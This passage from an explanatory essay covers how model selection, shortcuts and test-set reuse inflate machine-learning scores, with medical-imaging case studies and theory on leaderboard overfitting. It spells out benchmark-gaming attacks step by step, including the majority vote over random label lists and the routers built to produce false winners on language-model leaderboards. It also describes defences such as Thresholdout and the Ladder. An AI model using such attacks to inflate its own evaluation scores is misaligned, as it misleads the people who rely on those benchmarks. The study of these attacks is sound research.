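Here $p$ is about 0.92 and $q$ about 0.20, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a model. Their network had an AUC of 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The combined score is higher than both because in about 73 per cent of the pairs, the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. A second network, trained to recognise the hospital, identified it correctly in more than 99.9 per cent of images from these two sites. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

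The team had kept each patient's images on one side of the split, so 0.931 was a fair estimate for new patients from the same mixture of hospitals. But both hospitals were on both sides, and the mixture itself was a choice. To see how much it mattered, the team built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and with 5 per cent pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were divided:

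| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH (%) | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 / 0.1 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9 / 1 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1 / 9 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1 / 9.9 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A researcher who chose between these networks by their internal score would pick the one that did worst in Indiana. This is the best evidence in the study, since only the division of cases changed. The internal gain clearly failed to carry over to Indiana. It is less certain whether the imbalance also made the network worse there, because the Indiana set contained just 39 pneumonia images and the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest AUC overlap.

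The original network had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana. When Zech and colleagues set the threshold to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, the network wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the pneumonia-free images from its own hospitals and 77 per cent of those from Indiana. Three of the five comparisons between internal and external scores showed a significant drop, but networks trained on a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at their own hospital.

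### Convenient comparison groups

COVID-19 datasets had a more extreme version of this problem. Early in the pandemic, many teams took X-rays of infected patients from one public collection and X-rays of uninfected people from another, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical dataset with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Networks trained on it lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

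The team then looked for the features responsible. X-rays carry a marker showing left or right, and its style differed between the sources. When the team swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the networks' predictions shifted accordingly, and by more than when it swapped random patches of the same size. Simpler networks showed the same drop in performance. So did networks tested with stricter labels, which counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. The drop is therefore unlikely to be explained by a difference in how the two datasets defined a case alone.

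DeGrave and colleagues also found that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex in both datasets. If more men than women tested positive at both places, a network that relied on sex would keep part of its score. The Spanish test may therefore have been too easy, a weakness that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found in many shifted benchmarks.

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) showed how common such choices were in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*. They screened 2,212 search results on COVID-19 and chest imaging, examined 61 papers in detail and judged that none of the models had potential clinical use. Sixteen of the papers had used a public collection of pneumonia X-rays as the comparison group, often without mentioning that the images came from children aged one to five.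 A network could do well on such data by telling adults from children. Forty-seven papers reported only internal validation. One of the external tests that were reported used the model's own training data by mistake, because somebody had merged older public collections and reissued them under a new name.

Choosing a convenient comparison group is a form of selection, but it is not HARKing, because it generally happens before there are any results. Post hoc selection may also have occurred in the papers reviewed. Of the 215 deep learning papers that failed the review's documentation check, 132 did not properly explain how the team had chosen the final model. Many of the 61 papers also gave error rates on the test data without stating the threshold used, so readers can't tell whether the teams chose it after seeing the test results. Roberts and colleagues add that a whole field can overfit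 to a popular public dataset even if every team is careful.

The review assessed the papers' methods and reporting but did not rerun their models. It therefore gives no average drop in performance at new hospitals, and some of the rejected papers may have described models that work.

Better data removed some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. The test covered particular shortcuts and could not rule out others. Scores can also fall without a change of hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from one institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the first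 set and 0.67 on the second, for which collection continued eleven months longer.

### The photographs that a system rejects

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, and Thailand has too few specialists to check everyone with diabetes for it. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested Google's detection system on stored photographs of 7,517 patients from the national screening programme. The system caught 97 per cent of diseased cases (its sensitivity), compared with 73 per cent for the programme's graders. It correctly cleared 96 per cent of healthy cases (its specificity), compared with 98 per cent for the graders.

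Two kinds of selection made these figures look better. The team left out 4,595 of 29,943 photographs because the system, the local grader or both considered them ungradable, and it acknowledged that this may have inflated the system's performance. The expert panel also looked mainly at photographs on which the system and the grader disagreed. Where they agreed and the panel did not check, the team counted the result as correct, although both could have missed the same disease. When the team corrected for this using a sample of the agreed cases, the estimated sensitivity fell to 86 per cent for the system and 61 per cent for the graders.

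Clinics still had to deal with patients whose photographs were too poor for the system to assess. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that were using Google's system to detect eye disease. The nurses often worked in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their photographs, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. If the system caught 97 per cent of the diseased eyes it accepted but rejected a fifth of all diseased eyes, it would identify only about 78 per cent of all diseased eyes itself, and specialists would have to check the rejected fifth.

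The system failed as a service, but the field study did not measure whether accuracy on the accepted photographs had dropped. In response, the team had eye specialists review rejected photographs alongside the medical records, so that patients did not have to travel unnecessarily (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

The system later proved accurate in the clinic. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a registered prospective study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between 2018 and 2020. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening retinopathy was 91.4 per cent, against 84.8 per cent for regional retina specialists who read the same photographs, and specificity was nearly equal. (The 2019 study used a milder threshold for disease, so the change from 97 to 91 per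 cent does not show a decline.) By 2026, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026), Singapore had deployed a retinopathy system nationally in a semi-automated service.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

*More work to do before we know if AI is safe* (2021), a statement by Britain's screening advisers, the UK NSC, reported that no study had shown how AI affected breast screening in practice. No system the advisers reviewed had matched a pair of expert readers. The evidence has since changed, mainly because of a Swedish trial called MASAI.

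Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

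Finding more cancers is not necessarily better, since some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round or within two years. In the final results, published in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The team had decided to accept AI screening as non-inferior if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20 per cent higher. The upper confidence limit corresponds to a rate 18 per cent higher, which meets that test.

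The result does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. Yet Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, writes of "significant decreases". Hall thus replaces the trial's registered question with a more favourable one after the result was known.

Sensitivity did rise significantly, from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, while specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

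$$\frac{6.4}{6.4+1.55}\approx 0.805 \qquad\qquad \frac{5.0}{5.0+1.76}\approx 0.740$$

If the interval rate had stayed at 1.76, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers, and its value depends on how many of those needed treatment. Sánchez notes that the trial was not designed to measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

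MASAI differed from the failed COVID-19 models in several ways. It enrolled women as they came through the screening programme where the AI would be used, and assigned them to groups at random, so the researchers could not choose the comparison group. They registered the main outcome in advance and waited two years to measure it. Radiologists still read every mammogram and could correct the AI. In the Thai prospective study, specialists similarly checked each photograph. No study has varied these features one at a time, so nobody knows which mattered most. MASAI tested radiologists working with AI, so it could have succeeded even if the network itself loses accuracy at other sites.

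Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the trial used mammography equipment from only one vendor, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Evidence from elsewhere is mostly favourable. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) cites an observational German study of routine use in 463,094 women, in which cancer detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, at about the same recall rate. But *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) stresses that such gains depend on the tool and how a clinic uses it. AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, describes a unit where the AI missed 8 of 91 cancers and the staff judged it unsafe. With so few cancers, the true miss rate could be from about 4 to 17 per cent.

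### Recent external validations and their limits

Models still often perform worse at new sites, but the size of the drop varies widely. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) found lower external performance in all six studies it reviewed. In one, specificity fell from 94 to 70 per cent on older trauma patients, while sensitivity barely changed. In another, accuracy fell from 92.3 to 91.1 per cent. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4 to 98.2 per cent at a new hospital. It also lists a model based on movement or handwriting that was tested on speakers of a language left out of its training. That model's accuracy, averaged over patients and healthy people, fell from about 82 per cent to between 38 and 65 per cent. For uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye, *Imaging-based machine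 learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (2026) found three external validations whose results were about as good as the internal ones or better. In one of them the AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.931, possibly because the disease progressed at a different rate in the new patients. As with Torralba and Efros's image datasets, a change in score can reflect how hard the new cases are.

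Some internal scores are still hard to trust. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* (2026) cites a model with 99.36 per cent accuracy whose developers had added altered copies of the photographs before splitting the data. Copies of one photograph could then appear in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the score even as an estimate of accuracy on similar patients. The paper contrasts this with a retinopathy model whose agreement with the reference grades fell from 0.896 to 0.642 (1 is perfect agreement) when it was tested on a different dataset.

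These studies do not give a reliable average drop in performance, because teams decide whether to run an external test and whether to publish it. Only 18.8 per cent of the studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) had validated their models externally, and the review suggests that groups with stronger methods may be more willing to do so. That would make the published drops too small. But a striking failure may be easier to publish than another model that works as expected, which would make the published drops too large. Most comparisons also involve only one or two new sites, which can't represent the range of hospitals where a system might be used.

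Using an AI system can also change how doctors work. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. In a separate before-and-after study, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after they began using it routinely. A single study of that design can't show that AI caused the decline. If it did, doctors who rely on the system would do worse when it is unavailable, and a trial that compares them only with colleagues who have never used it would not detect the loss.

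## Theory: how far selection can inflate a test score

A drop in accuracy at a new hospital can come from both an inflated original score and a change in the data. To study the inflation separately, statisticians assume that the test examples and all later data come from the same distribution. They can then calculate how far selection alone can raise a score above a model's true accuracy.

### The best of many equal models

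Suppose that the team in the earlier example tests 100 equally good models instead of twenty, again with 1,000 examples, a true accuracy of 80 per cent and unrelated mistakes. The standard error of each score, roughly its typical distance from 80 per cent, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{1000}}\approx0.0126,$$

or 1.26 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The team should therefore expect its best model to score about 83.2 per cent, which is 3.2 points too high. With 10 models the expected inflation is 1.9 points, and with 10,000 it is just under 5.

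Inflation is usually smaller with real models, partly because they tend to fail on the same examples. If the correlation between the 100 scores is 0.75, the expected inflation halves to 1.6 points. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) found that the top 50 scores in a competition to predict photo quality were highly correlated. Real models also differ in quality. If their mistakes are unrelated but their true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the winner's score usually reflects quality as well as luck, and is only about 1.4 points too high.

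A more general formula covers models of any quality, whether or not their mistakes overlap. It starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average of $n$ independent examples strays far from its expected value. For a model $f$ that the team fixed before using the test set,

$$P\big(|A_S(f)-A_{\mathcal{D}}(f)|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

The chance that at least one of $k$ models strays by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the $k$ separate chances, or $2ke^{-2\varepsilon^2n}$. Statisticians call this step the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

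$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 100 models, 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, this ceiling is 6.4 points. It is larger than 3.2 because it applies to all 100 scores at once and holds for at least 95 per cent of possible test sets. With a million models, it rises only to 9.4 points, because $k$ appears inside a logarithm.

The error therefore grows in proportion to $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$. Blum and Hardt prove that no method of estimating the best model's accuracy from the same data can improve on this rate in general, even when all the models are fixed in advance. A team can halve this bound on the error by collecting four times as many test examples.

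### When earlier scores guide later models

The formula holds only if the list of models is fixed before anyone sees a test score. In practice, earlier scores usually guide the choice of later models, and this adaptivity can make the inflation far worse.

Blum and Hardt demonstrated the problem with an attack that involves no learning from the inputs at all. Suppose that a competition has 10,000 hidden test labels, each 0 or 1, and publishes the accuracy of every submission. A slightly strengthened version of their attack has three steps:

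1. Submit $k$ lists of random labels and note their scores.
2. Flip every label in each list that scored below 50 per cent, so that the list now scores above 50.
3. For each test example, take the majority vote of the $k$ lists, and submit the result.

A random list gets 5,000 labels right on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000}/2=50$ labels, or half a percentage point. After the flipping, each list is better than chance by $\sqrt{2/\pi}\times0.5\approx0.4$ points on average, so it gives the right label for any one test example with a probability of about 0.504.

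One such vote is nearly worthless, but 400 of them are not. The expected number of correct votes exceeds 200 by $400\times0.004=1.6$, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{400}/2=10$. The majority is therefore right with probability $\Phi(1.6/10)\approx0.56$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. In general,

$$\text{accuracy on the test set}\approx\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right).$$

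With 10,000 submissions this is $\Phi(0.80)\approx0.79$. The table compares the attack with simply keeping the best random list (all figures in per cent):

| Random submissions | Best single list | Majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3 | 53.2 | 50 |
| 400 | 51.5 | 56.3 | 50 |
| 2,500 | 51.7 | 65.5 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 51.9 | 78.8 | 50 |

True accuracy stays at 50 per cent because the attacker has learned nothing about how inputs relate to labels. (In the original version, Blum and Hardt discard the lists that score below 50 per cent instead of flipping them. That gives about 54 per cent with 400 submissions and 71 with 10,000.)

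Only the final submission depends on earlier scores, so this attack needs only one adaptive step. The union bound still holds if it counts every model that the attacker might have submitted. The attacker either flips each of the $k$ lists or keeps it as it is, so there are $2^k$ possible majority votes. Replacing $k$ with $2^k$ in the formula for $\varepsilon$ turns $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$ into roughly $\sqrt{k/n}$. For 400 submissions, the bound becomes 12 points, and the attack inflates the score by about 6.

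Blum and Hardt ran their version on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The final submission scored far above chance on those 4,000 and close to 50 per cent on the other 8,000. Rounding the published scores does not help much unless it is coarse, because the attack still works when scores are accurate only to about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. The competition platform Kaggle rounded to five decimal places.

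Ordinary methods of developing a classifier can have the same effect as submitting random labels. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) gives the example of explaining people's blood pressure by their intake of hundreds of foods. If an analyst picks the foods that look promising and then fits a model to them on the same data, the fit can look convincing even when none of the foods affects blood pressure.

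Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst of this kind. They generated training and holdout sets of 10,000 examples each. Every example had 10,000 random variables and a label unrelated to any of them. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. The analyst then let the 500 of these with the strongest training correlations vote on the label. This classifier scored over 63 per cent on the holdout set, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50 per cent.

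The arithmetic is nearly the same as for the attack. The selection rule picks variables whose correlations with the holdout labels average about 1.5 standard deviations from zero, or 0.015 per variable. Over 500 variables this adds up to 7.6, against a standard deviation of $\sqrt{500}\approx22$, and $\Phi(7.6/22)$ is about 0.63. The inflation came from checking the variables on the holdout set, as a careful analyst might.

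Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst case is milder when there are many possible labels. For $m$ classes, the inflation is at most of the order of the larger of $\sqrt{k/(mn)}$ and $k/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $k = 1{,}000$ submissions to a test set of $n = 50{,}000$ images, $\sqrt{k/n}$ is 14 percentage points with two classes, while the new bound is 2 points with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Both figures are rough because they leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

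### Limiting what a test score reveals

The attacker needs thousands of scores, each of which reveals a little about the hidden labels. An organiser can therefore protect a test set by releasing less information.

Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, an algorithm that lets an analyst query the holdout set without direct access to it. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, computes each submitted model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set. If the two differ by less than a threshold, say four points, it returns the training accuracy. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the threshold. When the budget runs out, it stops returning results.

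An analyst whose model does equally well on both sets therefore learns almost nothing about the holdout set. The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that changing any one holdout example barely changes the probability of any answer. The analyst then cannot learn the quirks of the sample, even by basing each question on earlier answers. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that the number of questions that expose overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size.

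In the simulation with no real signal, Thresholdout prevented the classifier from overfitting to the holdout set, and the accuracy it reported was valid to within its four-point tolerance. When the team gave 20 of the variables a weak relationship to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. But the settings in these experiments were looser than the proof requires. For an analyst to ask 1,000 questions and be 95 per cent sure that every answer is within five points, the theorem requires about seven million holdout examples, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say that they did not intend the proof's settings for direct use, so the evidence that the method works at ordinary sample sizes comes from the simulations.

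Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm is simpler. It stores the best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a margin $\eta$, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the participant learns only that the submission did not beat it by that margin.

The proof counts the possible histories of the record. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the record can improve by the margin $\eta$ at most about $1/\eta$ times. A list of when each improvement came and what the new score was contains everything that a participant has learned. This list takes roughly $(1/\eta)\log(k/\eta)$ bits, while the full list of scores would take at least $k$. A union bound over all such histories gives an error of about $\sqrt{\log(k/\eta)/(\eta n)}$. Increasing $\eta$ reduces this error but makes the published record less precise. The two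 effects balance when $\eta$ is about $((\log kn)/n)^{1/3}$, and the total error is then of the same order.

The error bound again depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm, even though participants may adapt as much as they like. It is still loose at realistic sizes. For 10,000 examples and 10,000 submissions, the best choice of margin guarantees the score only to within about 17 points either way. The Ladder did much better in the attack on 4,000 labels, where it overstated the score only slightly. In a series of random submissions, each new record is harder to beat than the last. Only about ten of 10,000 will set one, so an attacker who learns only about the records has about ten useful votes instead of 10,000.

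Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from Kaggle's photo competition through a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The rankings hardly changed, so the restriction would have done honest participants little harm. But there was little overfitting in that competition, so the replay did not test whether the Ladder prevents it.

Blum and Hardt cite earlier proofs that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than $n^2$ adaptively chosen questions. The Ladder avoids this limit because it tracks only the best score instead of reporting the accuracy of every submission. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds randomness to the algorithm and reduces the error from about $1/n^{1/3}$ to $1/n^{0.4}$. The Ladder also assumes that each participant uses only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*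 (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed for its guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts that one participant holds.

### How many bits it takes to describe a model

Most benchmarks have neither safeguard, and thousands of teams have tested models on the same examples. A bound based on the number of tests would be useless, since $\sqrt{k/n}$ exceeds 1 once there are more tests ($k$) than examples ($n$). Another approach is to ignore the tests and ask how much information about the test set the final model could contain.

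The reasoning is the same as for the Ladder. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), the paper that started this line of research, notes that Blum and Hardt's proof depends on the description length of the record of exchanges. If $b$ bits are enough to specify a model, there are only $2^b$ models it could have been. The union bound then limits the error to about

$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln2+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

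no matter how many models anyone tried on the way. The code for reading the description must not depend on the test set.

A deep network has millions of parameters, so listing them would take far too many bits. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, describe the training recipe instead. They imagine an expert referee who has been asleep since the test set was created, and who therefore knows everything that was known then but nothing discovered since. A model's description length is the length of the shortest instructions that would let this referee train a model with the same performance.

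The referee understands "train with momentum 0.9", because researchers had studied momentum, a way of smoothing the steps in training, before ImageNet existed. But the recipe must explain batch normalisation in full, because researchers invented it later and it may have become popular because it did well on the test set. The parameters add nothing to the recipe's length, since the referee obtains them by running the recipe on the public training data. The recipe must work for most random seeds, which also prevents a team from hiding a lucky seed in it.

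For ResNet-152, a network with 152 layers, Arora and Zhang needed 426 bits. Its measured error on 50,000 ImageNet images was 4.49 per cent, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five. They use a sharper form of the bound, which takes into account that low error rates vary less from sample to sample than rates near 50 per cent. The upper limit $p$ on the true error solves

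$$p=0.0449+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln2\;p(1-p)\,(426+16.6)}{50{,}000}}.$$

The additional 16.6 bits allow for 95 per cent confidence and for not fixing the length in advance. The resulting upper bound on the true error is 7.39 per cent, so reusing the test set can have hidden at most 2.9 percentage points of error.

The description takes 426 bits only if the referee already knows AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Otherwise it takes 729 bits, and the limit rises to 8.49 per cent. The total also depends on the rules for counting the information in English sentences. The bound is too loose to rank networks with similar errors. DenseNet-264, a rival network, had an error of 5.29 per cent and a limit of 8.08 per cent, so the bounds cannot establish which network is truly better.

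Still, the bound shows why heavy reuse of a test set need not badly inflate the score. Thousands of experiments may lead to a design that can be described in a few sentences, which cannot encode many quirks of 50,000 labels. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tests this explanation, and a one-bit version of the Ladder, on AI research agents.

### Many ways to be best

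Blum and Hardt suggested another reason for the benign results. If researchers react only when a model is clearly better than the previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder. This would fit with what *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found in over a hundred Kaggle competitions, which was little evidence of substantial overfitting.

The explanation assumes a single ranking, in which a new record has to beat every earlier one. Benchmarks for language models often have many tasks, and users weight them differently. Suppose model A has an error rate of 10 per cent on one task and 90 per cent on another, model B has 40 per cent on both, and model C has 90 per cent on the first and 10 per cent on the second. Model A is best for someone who cares only about the first task, model B for someone who cares about both equally, and model C for someone who cares only about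 the second. When there are many rankings, far more submissions can set a record in at least one of them, and each record reveals something about the test set.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, worked out the cost. They consider a leaderboard that tracks the best score so far under any weighting of $d$ criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only in proportion to $\log k$, as with the original Ladder. But the cost rises exponentially with $d$. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of $\log k$, the test set has to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$. For a million submissions, $\log k$ is about 14 and $\sqrt{k}$ is 1,000. (The actual sizes also depend on constants and on the accuracy required.)

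This limits every possible way of running such a leaderboard, even one that adds noise, or that names only an approximate winner and publishes no scores. The number of submissions that can take the lead one after another, each by a fixed margin under some weighting, can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. An adversary can use each new lead to learn the answer to one more question about the hidden data, so tracking the leaders becomes as hard as answering all the questions.

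Allouah and Duchi also attacked archived results from four language model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. The attacker took two existing models with complementary strengths and built thousands of routers, each of which randomly assigned every question to one of the two models. After seeing the leaderboard's feedback, the attacker combined the routers into one final router by majority vote. Allouah and Duchi split each benchmark's questions, giving the attacker feedback on one part and holding out another to check the result. They called the final router a false winner if it ranked above or level with every real model on the questions used for feedback but not on the held-out ones.

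They compared two kinds of feedback. In one, the leaderboard published a router's score on each task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. In the other, it published only new records in a single overall score. They ran 250 trials per benchmark:

| Benchmark | Routers published: task scores | Routers published: single score | False winners: task scores (%) | False winners: single score (%) |
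|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 1,018 | 2.2 | 93.2 | 56.0 |
| LiveBench | 529 | 2.3 | 88.4 | 76.0 |
| HELM Lite | 12,964 | 0.01 | 99.2 | 0.8 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 1,787 | 1.8 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| Average | | | 95.2 | 48.5 |

The second and third columns give the average number of random routers that the attacker learned anything about. These averages explain much of the difference between the two kinds of feedback. On HELM Lite, random routers almost never beat the best real model overall, so an attacker given only a single score had nothing to combine.

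The attacker also produced false winners using the single score, in 49 per cent of trials on average. In those trials the final router typically combined only two or three record-setters, so most of its advantage probably came from ordinary best-of-$k$ selection among thousands of routers. The rate was highest on LiveBench, where the attacker's part of the benchmark contained only 204 questions. No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial.

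Requiring a clear margin helps, as it does for the Ladder. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a point reduced the share of false winners to 66.8 per cent with task scores and 8.4 per cent with a single score. Larger margins reduced both shares further but also began to withhold real improvements.

These were deliberate attacks, with 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others. The attacker also started from two strong models, so a few points of inflation could be enough for first place. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem occurs in ordinary model development. They suggest tracing which comparisons guide later models, then checking whether the gains persist on fresh data. For now, their result weakens one explanation for the good record of older benchmarks and is a reason not to assume that the record extends to leaderboards with many criteria.

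### Weng's claim that deep learning remains untested

*On "Deep Learning" Misconduct* (Weng, 2022) draws a much stronger conclusion from selection, that deep learning methods have never had a real test and do not generalise. Deep learning teams train many networks with different random starting points and hyperparameters, then keep the one with the lowest error. Weng argues that if they use the test set to choose, the choice is part of training, so they have tested on their training data. If they also leave out the other networks' results, Weng argues, they have hidden data. Weng compares them to a lottery winner who advertises a technique for picking numbers without mentioning the losing tickets. The paper applies this charge to almost all deep learning.

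The formal support is a theorem about a deliberately useless classifier. *Why Deep Learning's Performance Data Are Misleading* (Weng, 2023) proves it in full. The classifier stores all the training examples. Given a new input, it finds the nearest stored example and returns that example's label if it is close enough. Otherwise it guesses at random. Its designer, who has the test set, tries new random seeds until the test score is good enough.

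Suppose that there are $l$ possible labels and that the classifier has to guess on $g$ test examples. One attempt gets every guess right with probability $1/l^g$, so the probability that $N$ independent attempts all fail to do so is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{l^g}\right)^N,$$

which approaches zero as $N$ grows. With enough attempts, the classifier will therefore reach zero error on the test set, though it is still guessing on anything new. Weng concludes that a low test error means nothing if the designer had the test set and unlimited time and storage.

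The theorem is correct, but it depends entirely on unlimited attempts. The expected number of attempts for $g$ guesses among $l$ labels is $l^g$, which is about $10^{30}$ for 100 guesses between two labels and $10^{10{,}000}$ for 10,000 guesses among ten. Weng's example of a large search has ten hyperparameters with three values each and 20 random starting points, or about 1.2 million networks. If all of them had a true accuracy of 80 per cent and made unrelated mistakes on 10,000 test examples, the best would be expected to score about two percentage points too high. The theorem does not show how much selection has inflated scores in practice, and Weng states that evidence of actual misconduct is beyond the paper's scope.

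Inflation can exceed two points, because adaptive choices can raise a score more than picking the best of a fixed list does, as the majority-vote attack demonstrates. But evidence about particular networks also counts against the general charge. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 with different seeds. The copies' ImageNet scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so reporting the best one would have added only about 0.2 points. Arora and Zhang conclude that the design of AlexNet, which Weng lists among the suspect projects, may have been independent of the 2012 data on which it won. They point out that its designers developed it on the 2010 contest's data, and that the deadline for the designers' paper fell before the 2012 contest began.

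Weng also objects when a team selects on a validation set and reports only the selected network. This objection mixes up the accuracy of one network with the reliability of the method that produced it. A final test on untouched examples still measures the chosen network fairly, but another team can't use it to predict how well a network trained the same way will do. For that, readers need the number of networks trained and their worst, average and best errors, which Weng recommends reporting. From the number of networks, they could also calculate how much a best-of-$k$ choice could have inflated the score.

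## Fresh test sets and deliberate tuning on the test set

Theory bounds how much inflation is possible, but to measure how much has occurred, researchers need data that nobody has used for tuning, or an experiment in which they control the tuning.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 consists of tiny colour pictures in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its makers took them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under about 75,000 keywords, and left many suitable pictures unused. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, built a new test set from these unused pictures. They traced every CIFAR-10 picture back to its keyword and kept nearly the same mix of keywords, which mattered because the mix is odd. For example, the most common keyword for aeroplanes is "stealth bomber". One researcher picked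 about 9,000 candidates, following the instructions that CIFAR-10's makers had given their student annotators, and a second discarded the unclear ones. The team then removed near-copies of existing CIFAR-10 pictures and ended up with a test set of about 2,000. They ran no classifier on the new pictures until the set was complete, so the models' performance could not influence which pictures were chosen.

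For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 pictures. They returned to the photo site Flickr, collected pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and paid crowd workers to judge which ones fitted their labels.

Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order of the models hardly changed, and the old and new accuracies lay close to a straight line. In per cent:

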